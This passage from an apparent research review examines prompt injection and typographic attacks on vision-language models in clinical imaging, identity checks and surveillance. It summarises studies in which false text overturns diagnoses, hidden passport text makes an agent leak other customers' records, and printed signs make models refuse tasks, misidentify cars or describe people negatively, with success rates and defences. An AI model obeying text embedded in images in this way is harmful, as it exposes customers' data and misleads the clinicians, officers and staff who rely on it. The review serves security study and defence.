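Products may also give a model text along with the image, such as earlier reports or a colleague's draft. Like writing in the picture, this text can conflict with what the image shows, and the model has to resolve the conflict.

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested models on 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal, paired with text from the patients' records. When they replaced the text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell from 83% to 18% for GPT-5 and to 17% for Gemini 3 Pro. When they replaced the X-ray and kept the text, both models still gave the original patient's diagnosis 82% of the time. Telling the models to put the image first made no meaningful difference.

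Both models also scored 83% with the text alone. A system that ignored the X-ray would score about 100 − 83 = 17% when the text pointed to the wrong answer, and this is almost exactly what the models scored. With the X-ray alone, GPT-5 scored 67% and Gemini 3 Pro 68%, so they could get some information from the image but hardly used it when text was available.

The newer models were better at ignoring largely irrelevant text. The team added up to five invented reports, mostly about other parts of the body, such as a knee or a wrist. With all five, GPT-5's score fell only from 86% to 84%, while the older LLaVA 1.5's fell from 79% to 66%. Text about the diagnosis itself seems harder to ignore.

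*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared the effects of true and false context on the same X-rays. It tested ten VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 240 cases with twelve findings to choose from. A false preliminary note changed 78.1% of the answers that had been correct from the image alone, and 85.3% of the new answers named the finding in the note. An X-ray from another patient, presented as the patient's own earlier X-ray, changed 35.7% of the correct answers, but only 18% of the new answers named the finding it was meant to suggest.

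No model scored above 36% from the image alone, so some of the overturned answers may have been lucky guesses. In a small trial, a prompt that warned GPT-5.5 about possible conflicts reduced the number of switches, so such instructions may sometimes help, even though they failed in the other two studies.

### Is it wrong to trust a colleague's label?

A doctor who ignored every note from a colleague would make worse diagnoses. Radiologists normally read an X-ray together with the patient's history, as Lee and colleagues point out, and the history makes their reports more accurate. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that diagnosis is inherently Bayesian, meaning that a pathologist combines what was likely beforehand with what the tissue shows. On this view, background knowledge is legitimate evidence, and a test of a diagnostic model should measure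 how much the image adds to it. The label "BRAF", the name of a gene, may well come from a laboratory test, which is better evidence of a mutation than the look of the cells.

Whether following labels pays off depends on how often they are right. Let a₀ be a model's accuracy without a label, a_T its accuracy with a true one and a_F its accuracy with a false one. Labels raise overall accuracy if the share of true labels is greater than

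(a₀ − a_F) / (a_T − a_F)

Averaged over the ten models in MC-CXR, accuracy was about 24% from the image alone, 66% with a correct preliminary note and 9% with a false one. The threshold is (24 − 9) / (66 − 9), or about 26%, so even quite unreliable notes would have helped these models on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct on about 93% of the thyroid mutations without a label. True labels raised its accuracy to 100% and false ones lowered it to 0%, so its threshold was about 93%. The better a model is at reading images, the more reliable labels must be to justify following them blindly. Real labels may well be correct more than 93% of the time, in which case a model that always copies them will score well.

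But such a model is useless as a second opinion. Take 10,000 slides labelled with a yes-or-no diagnosis, and assume again that 1% of the labels are wrong. A model that copies every label is right on 9,900 slides and catches none of the 100 errors. A model that ignored the labels and read the tissue with 90% accuracy would be right on only 9,000 slides, but it would disagree with about 90 of the 100 wrong labels. It would also disagree with 990 correct ones, so someone would have to check 1,080 slides to find those 90 errors, which may or may not be worth the time.

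The most defensible criticism of the models in these studies is therefore that they seldom reported the conflict between the label and the tissue. A careful colleague who noticed the mismatch would mention it, whichever they believed. The models in the histopathology study were explicitly invited to do so but mostly did not.

Training may improve this without making a model discard what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on pairs of slides with the same question, cancer type and hospital of origin but opposite findings, so that only the tissue distinguished them. Access to the slide then raised the model's accuracy by 15.3 points on their benchmark, compared with 2.8 points for the best published model. They did not test it with false labels.

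### Is "injection" the right word?

Clusmann and colleagues call the effect they describe "incidental prompt injection" and argue that clinicians can unknowingly take the attacker's role by writing on a slide. OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes such accidents, but NIST's does not.

"Injection" is a fair description when the user has told the model to disregard labels and it follows one anyway, because text from outside has overridden the user's instruction. In a third of the 3,888 observations, the image carried a label or logo and the prompt included an instruction to disregard it. The term fits less well when the user simply asks for the tumour stage and the model repeats the stage on the label. The model is then still doing its task, using evidence the user never ruled out, which is closer to being misled by a false label than to obeying a command.

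The name for this problem affects who deals with it. A hospital that treats it as a security problem may look for intruders and for images that contain commands, but a handwritten "T4" from its own pathologist would pass both checks. Laboratories already have procedures for mislabelled specimens, and a wrong note on a slide is at least as much a matter for those procedures as for the security team.

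## Can face recognition be attacked through written instructions?

A passport gate or phone lock that only compares two faces can't be attacked through written instructions, because no part of it takes instructions. But companies and researchers are adding language models alongside the comparison to detect fake faces and read identity documents, and those models can follow written instructions. In one demonstration, hidden text in a passport made an identity-checking system leak other customers' records. Nobody seems to have published a test in which writing made a face recognition system accept the wrong person.

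### How a face matcher decides

Suppose a traveller stands at a passport gate. In the pipeline that Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, describe, a detector first finds the face and draws a box around it. Software then locates the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the picture so that they sit in standard positions. This alignment helps: it raised the accuracy of Google's FaceNet from 98.87% to 99.63% on a common test. A network turns the aligned face into a face embedding. Finally, software compares this list of numbers with the one for the passport photo, often by cosine similarity:

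cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The gate opens if the result is above a threshold.

Real embeddings usually have hundreds of entries, but three are enough for an invented example. Let the passport photo be a = (2, 1, 2), the traveller b = (2, 2, 1) and a stranger c = (1, −2, 2). All three have length 3, so

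cos(a, b) = (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 ≈ 0.89

cos(a, c) = (2 − 2 + 4) / 9 ≈ 0.44

With a threshold of 0.6, the gate accepts the traveller and rejects the stranger.

If someone holds up a card that says "open the gate", the software will normally crop it out before the network processes the face. Words written on the forehead would stay in the picture and might shift the embedding slightly, as a smudge would. But the network can only produce numbers, which the software then compares with those of stored faces, so prompt injection in the strict sense doesn't apply to this kind of matcher.

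Some researchers have adapted CLIP into a face matcher, according to *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Because CLIP's encoder represents written words, a typographic attack, such as a name written on the forehead, might conceivably move the matcher's embedding more than a smudge would, though the matcher still couldn't follow a written instruction.

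### What does threaten the matcher

An attacker can change the numbers without using words. Suppose the stranger puts on glasses or a hat with a computed pattern that moves the embedding from (1, −2, 2) to (2, −1, 2). The similarity to the passport photo is now 7/9, or about 0.78, and the gate opens. Kilany and Mahfouz call this impersonation. In obfuscation, the attacker tries to avoid matching their own photo. AdvFaces, a network that makes small digital changes to a face picture, avoided a match in 97.22% of attempts. ProjAttacker instead projects a pattern of light onto the face, so the attacker doesn't have to wear anything.

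In a morphing attack, someone blends two people's faces into one passport photo, and one of the two people applies for a passport with it. The aim is a photo that matches both. If the blend's embedding fell exactly halfway between a and c, at (1.5, −0.5, 2), its similarity to each would be about 0.85, and both people could use the same passport. Real morphing blends pictures rather than embeddings, so the result will be less exact.

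In a presentation attack that uses a good printed photograph of the traveller, the matcher correctly reports the same face, because the photograph's embedding is close to the traveller's. A separate component has to detect that the face is printed on paper. In a biometric injection attack, the false picture bypasses the camera. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar and Ramachandra, 2026) describes the equivalent for identity documents, in which the attacker supplies a picture through an upload page, a hijacked video stream or another digital route. Detectors that look for paper grain or the pixel grid of a screen may then find nothing.

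The word "injection" causes a lot of confusion here because it refers to two different attacks. In a biometric injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds an image, such as a deepfake, directly into the system. The image doesn't need to contain any words. Prompt injection relies on instructions that the model reads, and these can reach it through an ordinary camera, for example as hidden text on a passport. Biometric Update's *Prompt injection attacks* mixes the two when it suggests that computer vision could spot a fraudulent visual ID and signal "the injection attempt". A bank buying protection against "injection" should ask the seller which kind it covers.

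### Language models as matchers and spoof detectors

A developer could ask a vision-language model whether two pictures show the same person, but there is little reason to. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's was 10.43% on one collection of faces and 34.98% on a harder one. Many of the models also gave too few distinct scores to set a strict threshold. One produced only two values, and only four models could operate at a false match rate of 0.1%.

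Dedicated matchers do far better than foundation models. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025), the matcher ArcFace recognised 98.67% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%. The study also covers combining the two kinds of model and explaining matches. If a language model only explains a decision the matcher has already made, an injection could falsify the explanation but not change the decision. An injection could do more harm if the language model also settled borderline cases.

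Detecting spoofs and morphs is a more promising use. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute gave 16 open models a face picture and asked in plain language whether it showed a real person or an attack, such as a printed photo or screen replay. The models had to answer with a score between 0 and 1. For morphs, the researchers changed only the description of the attack. This setup makes injection possible because the model receives the developer's question and an outsider's picture together.

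The team then tried four other methods. The table shows the lowest average error for each, which is the mean of the rate of attacks accepted and the rate of genuine faces rejected. Guessing would give an error of about 50%.

| Method | Spoofs | Morphs | Uses a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an unadapted VLM for a score | 32.9% | 19.4% | Yes |
| Train a classifier on the VLM's probabilities for "yes" and "no" | 31.0% | 8.0% | Yes |
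| Train a classifier on an unchanged vision encoder | 24.4% | 5.0% | No |
| Fine-tune a VLM | 16.3% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a vision encoder with a classifier | 14.9% | 3.7% | No |

An unadapted VLM is not good enough at detecting spoofs. InternVL3-8B had an error of 9.2% on one dataset and 47.3% on another. Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but the error still ranged from 3.2% on the dataset used for training to 26.6% on a different one.

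The last two rows matter most for security. A vision encoder with a simple classifier did about as well as a whole VLM, and it can't follow instructions because it has no language model. Several of these encoders come from CLIP or from VLMs, however, so misleading words in an image might still affect them as a typographic attack. The developer also loses the VLM's written reasoning, which may be useful to an investigator but isn't necessary for a gate to work.

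The experiments cover ordinary spoofs and morphs, without added text. The robustness test in *MS-MFAD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out added text. The team, which includes staff of the Chinese lender Mashang Consumer Finance, trained small models based on Qwen-VL to recognise 16 kinds of physical and digital attack and explain their verdicts. Under pixel attacks computed with full access to the weights, accuracy fell by only 3.2%. In the medical tests, however, resistance to computed changes did little to predict resistance to injected text. Professionals rated the evidence in the model's explanations at 4.57 out of 5. High ratings on honest inputs could be a drawback under attack if reviewers have learned to trust the explanations.

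Cropping protects a spoof detector less reliably than it protects a matcher. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier face model for ignoring signs of forgery in clothing and backgrounds. A detector that uses those signs has to process the area around the face, where an attacker could most easily place writing.

### Identity documents and remote sign-ups

When someone opens a bank account online, the bank usually asks for a picture of an identity document and a selfie. The industry calls this a "know your customer" (KYC) check. A model that checks the document can't ignore the text on it, because most of what it has to check is text.

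Das and colleagues surveyed work on forged documents and found that general VLMs did badly without special training, with equal error rates above 45% in one study. After fine-tuning, a small VLM in that study reached 0.93% on Chilean identity cards and 5.99% on Mexican ones. Das and colleagues also tested models on synthetic cards that were new to them, and even the strongest public models accepted more than 25% of the fakes at a setting meant for security. These tests used ordinary forgeries, so they don't show what the models would do with a card that also contained instructions.

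At least one vendor publicly says it uses a VLM for this work. In *The New KYC Threat Model*, Simonchik (2026) writes that a product from his company, Incode, uses a VLM to analyse documents and also checks the user's behaviour and device. Mashang helped build a spoof detector, which suggests that lenders are interested too, although a research paper doesn't show that a model is in service. Outsiders can't easily tell how many other vendors use language models, or whether those models can approve anyone.

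The most direct demonstration so far was in March 2026, when Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro showed a passport containing hidden instructions at a security conference in San Francisco. According to Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ at [un]prompted 2026* (2026), the test system used Anthropic's Claude Code as an agent with access to a customer database. The agent followed the passport's instructions and put other customers' records on the verification page. The team also ran 2,600 automated tests on 13 models to find instructions that worked often, but the company's summary gives no success rates.

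Simonchik places the weak point between the software that extracts text from the passport and the agent that acts on it. The developer may require the agent to return a name, a number and a date in a fixed format, but the agent could still obey a command before it fills in the form, or put stolen data in a valid field. Trend Micro also warns that strict formats are not sufficient protection.

Bulatov, in *KYC in the age of LLMs*, says the agent in the demonstration sent all the stored personal data to an outside address, but Trend Micro says the records appeared on the verification page. Trend Micro's version is more likely to be right because it ran the test. Bulatov is also chief technology officer of OCR Studio, which sells conventional text recognition, so he has a commercial reason to argue that language models should never process raw documents. Simonchik promotes an Incode product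 against "injection-based document fraud", which in context most likely means fake images fed in digitally. Park demonstrated a different attack. Simonchik reports that the product caught 100% of the attacks in a controlled test, but gives no figure for documents that carry instructions.

The demonstration shows that prompt injection can compromise an identity check. The attack worked through the passport's text and resulted in a data leak, not a false identity, so it doesn't show that face matching is vulnerable. It was also run in a research set-up rather than against a real bank. Still, an agent that can write to a customer database might be able to mark a check as passed, however accurate the face matcher is.

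### Could writing get a fake face accepted?

Without a direct test, the risk has to be inferred from tests of other VLMs. The closest experiment is probably *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026), in which researchers placed text over pictures and asked VLMs whether the pictures were real or AI-generated. The text was meant to make the VLMs label real pictures as AI-generated or AI-generated pictures as real, and it succeeded in 32% to 41% of cases, depending on its position.

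The researchers also reversed the attack. For each model, they took 100 pictures it had misclassified and added text that supported the right answer. An instruction corrected 74% of the errors made by a model called Ivy, and a plain label corrected 61% of those made by another, Veritas++. Random text corrected 38% of Ivy's errors and 15% of Veritas++'s. The meaning of the words clearly mattered, but about half of the effect on Ivy could have come from the presence of any text. A spoof detector could therefore behave erratically when someone wears a T-shirt with a slogan, even one unrelated to faces.

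*Devil in the Lens* (2026) provides more general support. It used 600 images to test prompt injection on 12 VLMs of the kind people might use in smart glasses. The attacks worked best when the model had to make an explicit judgement or give practical guidance, and deciding whether a face is genuine is an explicit judgement. Stronger reasoning didn't necessarily make a model more resistant.

These results might overstate the danger for two reasons. First, a model fine-tuned on thousands of spoofs to answer one narrow question may have become less responsive to other instructions, although medical fine-tuning gave little protection against false captions. Second, a model may have much clearer evidence when detecting a sheet of paper in front of a camera than when detecting an AI-generated picture. Some VLM-based spoof detectors would probably still accept a fake because of writing in the picture,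 but any estimate of how often would be a guess. Researchers could measure this without much expense by adding neutral and misleading text to the spoof datasets that Idiap used and comparing the fine-tuned VLM with the fine-tuned encoder.

### Do language models widen the attack surface?

Kilany and Mahfouz think face recognition can be attacked through written instructions. They write in their survey that face verification systems increasingly include VLMs and that this creates "new attack surfaces". The conclusion is reasonable, but their examples give it little support because none is a written instruction. They cite AnyAttack, which computes misleading images for VLMs, and patches that disturb the link between image and text. Two other methods they list, ProjAttacker and DPA, target face recognition in general, so they would be a threat even without a language model.

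A better argument is that a VLM adds a component that can take instructions, which the old pipeline lacked. Whether this makes the whole system less secure depends on how much authority the VLM has. Suppose an existing spoof detector misses 5% of spoofs and a VLM misses 20%, each wrongly rejects 2% of genuine users, and their errors are independent. These numbers are invented:

| Who can approve a face | Spoofs missed | Spoofs missed if writing always fools the VLM | Genuine users rejected |
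|---|---|---|---|
| Existing detector alone | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Both must approve | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Either can approve | 24% | 100% | 0.04% |

Adding the VLM widens the attack surface, but if both it and the old detector must approve, even a perfect injection makes it no easier for a fake to get in than before. Requiring both approvals also doubles the number of rejected customers, which gives a company an incentive to let the VLM overrule the old detector. An injection could then let in every spoof. The two systems' errors would probably not be fully independent in practice, so the second row is somewhat optimistic about ordinary spoofs.

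This reasoning applies only to the decision to accept or reject. An agent with access to other customers' records can leak them regardless of which rule the company uses, as in Park's demonstration.

### Which errors do the most harm?

A false match lets one person pass as another, or in a police search may put an innocent person under suspicion. The more people a search covers, the more false matches it is likely to produce. If 1 in 10,000 comparisons between strangers gives a false match (0.01%), a search through a million strangers would produce about 100.

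A stricter threshold reduces false matches but causes more false rejections. When the false match rate for ArcFace was lowered from 0.01% to 0.001%, the share of genuine pairs it recognised fell from 98.67% to 96.97%. For 10,000 genuine users, that means about 303 rejections instead of 133. Most of these people can try again or show their papers to staff, but a rejection can be serious for someone who can only reach a bank account or benefit payment through an app.

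A missed spoof is usually worse than either for the person whose face the attacker has copied. The attacker deliberately targets that person and can repeat a spoof that works, whereas false match rates measure how often the system confuses strangers who happen to look alike. Tightening the matcher's threshold doesn't help much, because a good copy of the victim's face is similar to the real one.

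Injected text can't cause a false match in an ordinary matcher. But if a vision-language model checks for spoofs, injected text could plausibly make it miss one, and text that casts doubt on a picture could cause a false rejection. An attacker would gain far more from a missed spoof, so a company testing for injection should start with the spoof detector.

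## Can people in view of a surveillance camera instruct the system that watches them?

People in view of a surveillance camera can in principle instruct the system if it passes its pictures to a VLM that raises alerts or writes descriptions. In laboratory tests, words on a civilian car have made a model identify it as a police car, and printed text has made models ignore questions that the attacker had never seen. But nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on a commercial surveillance product, and the physical tests placed the text only a few metres from the camera.

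### What the new products do

Older security cameras raise an alert when enough pixels change between frames, or use a fixed detector that marks people and vehicles. Vendors have now added models that let staff describe in their own words what they want to find.

The camera company Verkada introduced plain-language search in May 2024. Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* explains that a detector crops images of people and vehicles from the footage. When a guard types "FedEx truck", an open-source version of CLIP finds the cropped images that best match the words. The system served more than 31,000 organisations and processed over 800 million cropped images a day.

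As in other uses of CLIP, words in the picture can change the ranking of results but can't give the search an instruction. A van with a false company name on its side would probably turn up in a search for that company. A guard would want it to, since the name on a van is usually the best clue. In July 2026 Verkada said it was working with NVIDIA on its next generation of search, so these details may have changed.

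American police use similar tools on a large scale. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* describes a tool that searches for people and vehicles in video, number plate reader data and footage shared by other agencies. Thousands of law enforcement agencies in 49 states can search Flock's data, according to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026). 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for particular people, some of which mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Flock says in *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security Teams Respond Faster* (2026) that FreeForm works without face recognition. Written instructions couldn't steer face recognition.

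Alerts are more exposed than search if a VLM decides when to raise them. In January, Motorola Solutions (2026) presented Avigilon Visual Alerts, which uses generative AI to scan a site's cameras for conditions that staff describe, such as "blocked fire exit". The company said in 2025 that a related product used large language models. That alone doesn't show whether the model processes the images, because it could instead just translate the staff's description into settings for an ordinary detector.

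Two chipmakers are more explicit. Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a sample application in which a small VLM checks live video against up to four prompts written by the user. NVIDIA's *How Vision-Language Models Enable Video Understanding* describes a template that companies can build into their own products to search, question and summarise video. Both designs put the operator's words and the camera's pictures into one model, which makes prompt injection possible.

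Some products also describe what they film, in writing or aloud. In February Verkada (2026) released a feature that uses vision, audio and language models to warn off loiterers. It can describe a person's clothes over a loudspeaker. If the person stays, it can start a siren or send for the police, depending on how the customer has set it up. Verkada also added one-click summaries of the footage in incident reports. Amazon's Blink home cameras offer written video descriptions, which Amazon presents as a way to understand what is happening around the house (*Blink Introduces Single Event Alert*).

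### An attacker who is already in the picture

People under surveillance are already in front of the camera, while an attacker who targets a hospital has to get text into a file. Some people on camera, such as thieves or protesters, have a reason to mislead the system. However, they have no access to the operator's questions, and the same footage may go to one model that detects smoke, another that counts visitors and a third that writes a summary the next morning.

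Text in view of the camera could do four kinds of damage, and they differ in how likely anyone is to notice.

| Outcome | Example | How it would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The model reports nothing while someone climbs a fence | Someone watches the recording for another reason |
| False alarm | The model reports smoke where there is none | A guard checks the picture |
| Framing someone else | A police drone follows the wrong car | An officer inspects the car, perhaps after stopping it |
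| Corrupted record | A summary leaves out a fight | A reader compares the summary with the footage |

Evasion is the hardest to measure. Suppose text suppresses an alert in 1 of every 10,000 clips. A manager who reviews 300 random clips has about a 3% chance of finding such a clip, and would need to review about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The recording of the event still exists, but staff who rely on alerts have no particular reason to open it. If they later search it with the same kind of model, the search may miss the event too.

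Staff quickly discover false alarms, so they are less useful to an attacker, although staff who receive many may stop checking. The closest evidence that text can cause false alarms comes from the surgical tests described earlier, in which a false notice of bleeding made one model report blood in almost every clip that had none.

### Text written for an unknown question

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for someone who can't query the system and doesn't know what its user will ask. The attacker knows only public facts, such as the system's name.

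In a small preliminary test, the team told four chatbots that they were called Nova and asked them to count the traffic lights in a picture that contained an order to answer "no" instead. All four obeyed the order when it was addressed to Nova, two obeyed when it was addressed to nobody, and none obeyed when it was addressed to a different name. One picture is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a model may treat its own name as a sign that a message is meant for it.

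For the main tests, a language model wrote many candidate texts. The team kept the one that a separate VLM could transcribe most reliably from varied positions, then used CLIP to predict which part of a scene would get the most attention. None of these steps required the target system. The attack aims to make the target give a fixed reply to any question, which is relevant to surveillance because an alert often depends on a yes-or-no answer.

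The team tested the text on ten models in two simulators, one of a city and one of indoor spaces, using over 100 user questions that asked the models to describe the scene, plan a job or choose a direction. An attack succeeded if the reply contained the attacker's word. The success rate was between 88% and 98% against GPT-4o, depending on the task and simulator, and between 16% and 35% against Claude 3.5 Haiku. Attacks that earlier researchers had tuned to one question worked much less well when the question changed.

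These rates may be somewhat too high, because words like "stop" and "no" can also appear in a reply that the text didn't influence, and the team reports no rate for scenes without the text. Newer versions have also replaced all of the models.

In the physical tests, a robot vehicle with a camera had to find its way past a printed text, usually on a paper bag. Six models gave the attacker's reply 80% to 98% of the time overall, but distance made a large difference:

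| Model | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 82% | 70% | 36% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 98% | 96% | 77% | 69% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 98% | 89% | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 96% | 96% | 85% | 53% | 31% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 92% | 89% | 76% | 59% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 67% | 50% | 36% | 5% |

In tests by Ling and colleagues, the attack's success rates were between 53% and 82% at a viewing angle of 45 degrees, but fell to between 3% and 31% at 60 degrees. These results only partly support their claim that the attack is highly robust to changes in viewpoint. Many security cameras hang high on a wall and film people at a steep angle. Darkness offered less protection, with success rates between 55% and 97% at night.

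The name may be a bigger obstacle outside the laboratory. In the study, every model's instructions called it Nova. A passer-by may be able to see who made a camera, but the model that analyses its footage could come from another company and have no name in its instructions.

### Words on the wrong car

CloudTrack is a research system that lets a drone find and follow an object from a description. A detector called GroundingDINO first marks every object of the right general type, such as all the cars in view, and a VLM then checks which of them fits the full description. Burbano and colleagues attacked this second stage with CHAI, their method for designing misleading signs.

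In their scenario, police send a drone to find a missing patrol car of the Santa Cruz Police Department. The attacker puts words on a civilian car so that the drone follows it instead. The team made the street scenes in a driving simulator, took pictures from varied heights and angles, and added the words digitally. An attack counted as successful if the VLM identified the civilian car as the police car.

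| Pictures | Model | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to design the words | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% |
| Used to design the words | InternVL2.5 | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% |
| New | GPT-4o | 0% | – | 91.0% |
| New | InternVL2.5 | 15.0% | – | 66.5% |
| New, with simulated rain | GPT-4o | – | – | 80.1% |
| New, with simulated rain | InternVL2.5 | – | – | 76.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a peak of 95.5% for this task, but the highest rate in its results is 92.5%. With no words on the car, InternVL2.5 picked out a civilian car about one time in seven. If the words never corrected a wrong answer, they changed about 61% of the otherwise correct answers on new pictures. That model also did worse in dry weather than in rain, but the difference is probably noise.

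The choice of words accounted for most of the attack's success. With CHAI's phrases in plain colours, the rates were already 87% for GPT-4o and 85% for InternVL2.5, and optimised colours added only five to eight points. In the drone landing test, by contrast, colour made a large difference for GPT-4o.

In the team's example, the words only named the police department, so this was a typographic attack with a false label and no command. The label was somewhat plausible because real patrol cars carry the same kind of lettering. Without an attack, the model wouldn't confirm that an unmarked police cruiser belonged to Santa Cruz because it lacked such markings. An officer looking down from a helicopter might make the same mistake, though probably not with a sports car, which the model accepted as a police car in the example.

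The attacker in CHAI also knew the description that the police had given the drone and took words from it. People under surveillance usually don't know the description. They might guess it well enough if the drone were searching for a patrol car, but could hardly do so if it were searching for a particular stranger's jacket.

The most worrying use of this result is to frame someone, because an attacker can put words on another person's property. The result is weaker evidence that people can give the system commands. The paper opens with an illustration in which a sign makes a police drone give up its search, restart and fall to the ground. The team didn't test that scenario, and it could happen only if the drone's software let the model restart the drone.

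### False descriptions of people

A written summary may last longer than the alert that led to it. An insurer, a manager or a police officer could read the summary weeks later without watching the footage, and a false sentence about a person could seriously harm that person.

The July 2026 study of wearable cameras, *Devil in the Lens*, comes closest to testing this. The researchers put printed text in indoor scenes, took more than 200 pictures with Meta smart glasses and gave the pictures to 12 VLMs. They tested whether the text could make a model refuse its task, point to the wrong exit, call a dangerous path safe, use offensive language, describe a person negatively or put a negative slant on an event. They used another model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether each attack had worked.

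The table shows success rates for the three goals that matter most for surveillance, before and after the researchers applied a filter. In a security system, a refusal would be a missed alert.

| Model | Refuses the task | Describes a person negatively | Slants an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% → 15% | 69% → 4% | 8% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% → 4% | 77% → 12% | 4% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% → 0% | 92% → 4% | 31% → 12% |
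| GPT-4o | 35% → 4% | 54% → 8% | 15% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% → 12% | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the 12 models never gave the negative description, so reading text doesn't inevitably cause this weakness. Gemini 3 Flash almost never refused its task but nearly always described the person negatively. A vendor that tested only whether text can switch off its alerts could therefore miss a serious problem in its summaries.

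Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 trials for each, so small differences between them mean little. The abstract gives 60% as the highest success rate in real settings, but several rates in the detailed results are 100%, so the 60% may be an average over conditions. The detailed results come from well-lit pictures taken within two metres. Distance weakened this attack too. The average rate fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at 2.5 metres for Qwen3-VL-235B, and from 26% to zero for GPT-4o.

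The filter finds text in the picture, uses a small language model to score how likely each piece is to act as a malicious instruction, and blurs the high-scoring pieces. The highest attack success rate after filtering, across all models and goals, was 23%. The researchers expect little loss of ordinary performance but give no figures. Because the filter looks for instructions, it might well leave a police department's name on a car untouched.

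They also built a defence inside the model, which compares the original picture with the filtered one and weakens the parts that differ most. On the two models they tried, it reduced wrong directions from 35% to 8% and from 4% to 0%, the same as the filter alone. It also needs the filter's output, and there is no evidence yet that it improves on the filter.

A summary of a long video might be harder to corrupt than a description of one picture, because a sign may be visible for only a few seconds in hours of footage. The earlier test is some evidence for this, since false captions rarely changed answers about what a whole clip showed. But they changed most of the correct answers about single events, and a security summary often depends on one brief event.

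### Logos and clothing

Some attacks on surveillance use things people wear but contain no instruction. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) kept the outline of a familiar logo and used software to change its colours and position until CLIP assigned the picture to a category the attacker had chosen. The attack had to work on an ordinary picture and an infrared picture of the same scene at once, which matters because many cameras switch to infrared at night.

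On CrowdHuman, a dataset of pictures of people, the altered logo produced the chosen category in both pictures 90% of the time. On three other datasets, the rate was between 29% and 71%. A random patch never produced it. The team also tested the same pictures on six VLMs that write text. On average, 30% of captions for ordinary pictures and 41% for infrared ones described the false category as a real object. Removal methods from digital watermarking research helped only partly, and the best one cut the success rate against CLIP from 64% to 22%.

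The logo changes what the model reports, as a false label would, but the effect comes from computed colours, so this borderline case is closer to an adversarial patch than to prompt injection. The experiment also does not show that a printed shirt would work. The software designed a new logo for each pair of pictures, trying up to 4,000 designs per pair, and needed CLIP's full list of scores each time. The team added the logos digitally and estimated their infrared appearance with another model.

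Adversarial clothing instead aims to keep the wearer from being detected at all. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, computed patterns for a full outfit by simulating how the cloth moves as someone walks. They designed the patterns with full access to YOLOv3, a widely used detector, then printed the outfit and filmed it in 200 clips.

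YOLOv3 failed to detect the wearer properly in 86.2% of frames, but the wearer stayed hidden throughout only 39.6% of the clips. A system that raises an alert after a single clear detection would therefore have caught the wearer in about 60% of the clips. The outfit also worked on four detectors that the team hadn't used to design it, which failed in 63% to 84% of frames.

The patterns contain no words and work without a language model, so they threaten older cameras as much as new ones. They can also affect products that add a language model later in the process. If a detector decides which people to crop and pass on, anyone the detector misses never reaches the search tool or the VLM.

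### How close the tests came to a real camera

None of these experiments used a commercial surveillance product. CloudTrack is a research system, and its pictures were simulated. Ling and colleagues used a robot vehicle. In the wearable study, the glasses served only as a camera for models that the researchers ran separately. The clothing test used real clothes and real video, but with publicly available detectors.

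The size of the text in the picture is probably the most important difference. In simulations by Ling and colleagues, the success rate fell to between 0% and 38% when the object carrying the text covered 3% of the picture. At a distance of ten metres, a wide-angle camera with a 90-degree view covers an area about 20 metres wide and 11 metres high, so a sheet of A4 paper takes up about 0.03% of the picture, a hundredth of the 3% in those simulations.

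This protects a system that gives its model the whole scene at once. It protects less if the software crops each person and enlarges the crop, because the text then fills much more of the image the model receives. Verkada's search tool does this before it passes pictures to CLIP. Even then, the camera needs enough resolution to make the letters readable. A doorbell or shop counter camera films people from one or two metres away, the range at which the published attacks worked best.

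## Who could carry out such attacks, and have any happened outside the laboratory?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case in which someone outside a test used words in an image to mislead a car, a diagnostic model, a face recognition system or a surveillance camera. People already plant prompt injections on web pages for AI systems to read. Whether the method spreads to the four sectors depends largely on the resources an attack would require and whether an easier crime would achieve the same thing.

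### What an attacker would need

| Sector | Access | Knowledge of the prompt | Number of tries | A simpler way to a similar end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and drones | A spot the camera will film | Helps a lot in designing a sign | One or more per passing vehicle | Standing in the road, covering a real sign |
| Medical images | The file, or the link to the model | Hardly needed for a false diagnosis | Usually one per patient | Ransomware, altering the written report |
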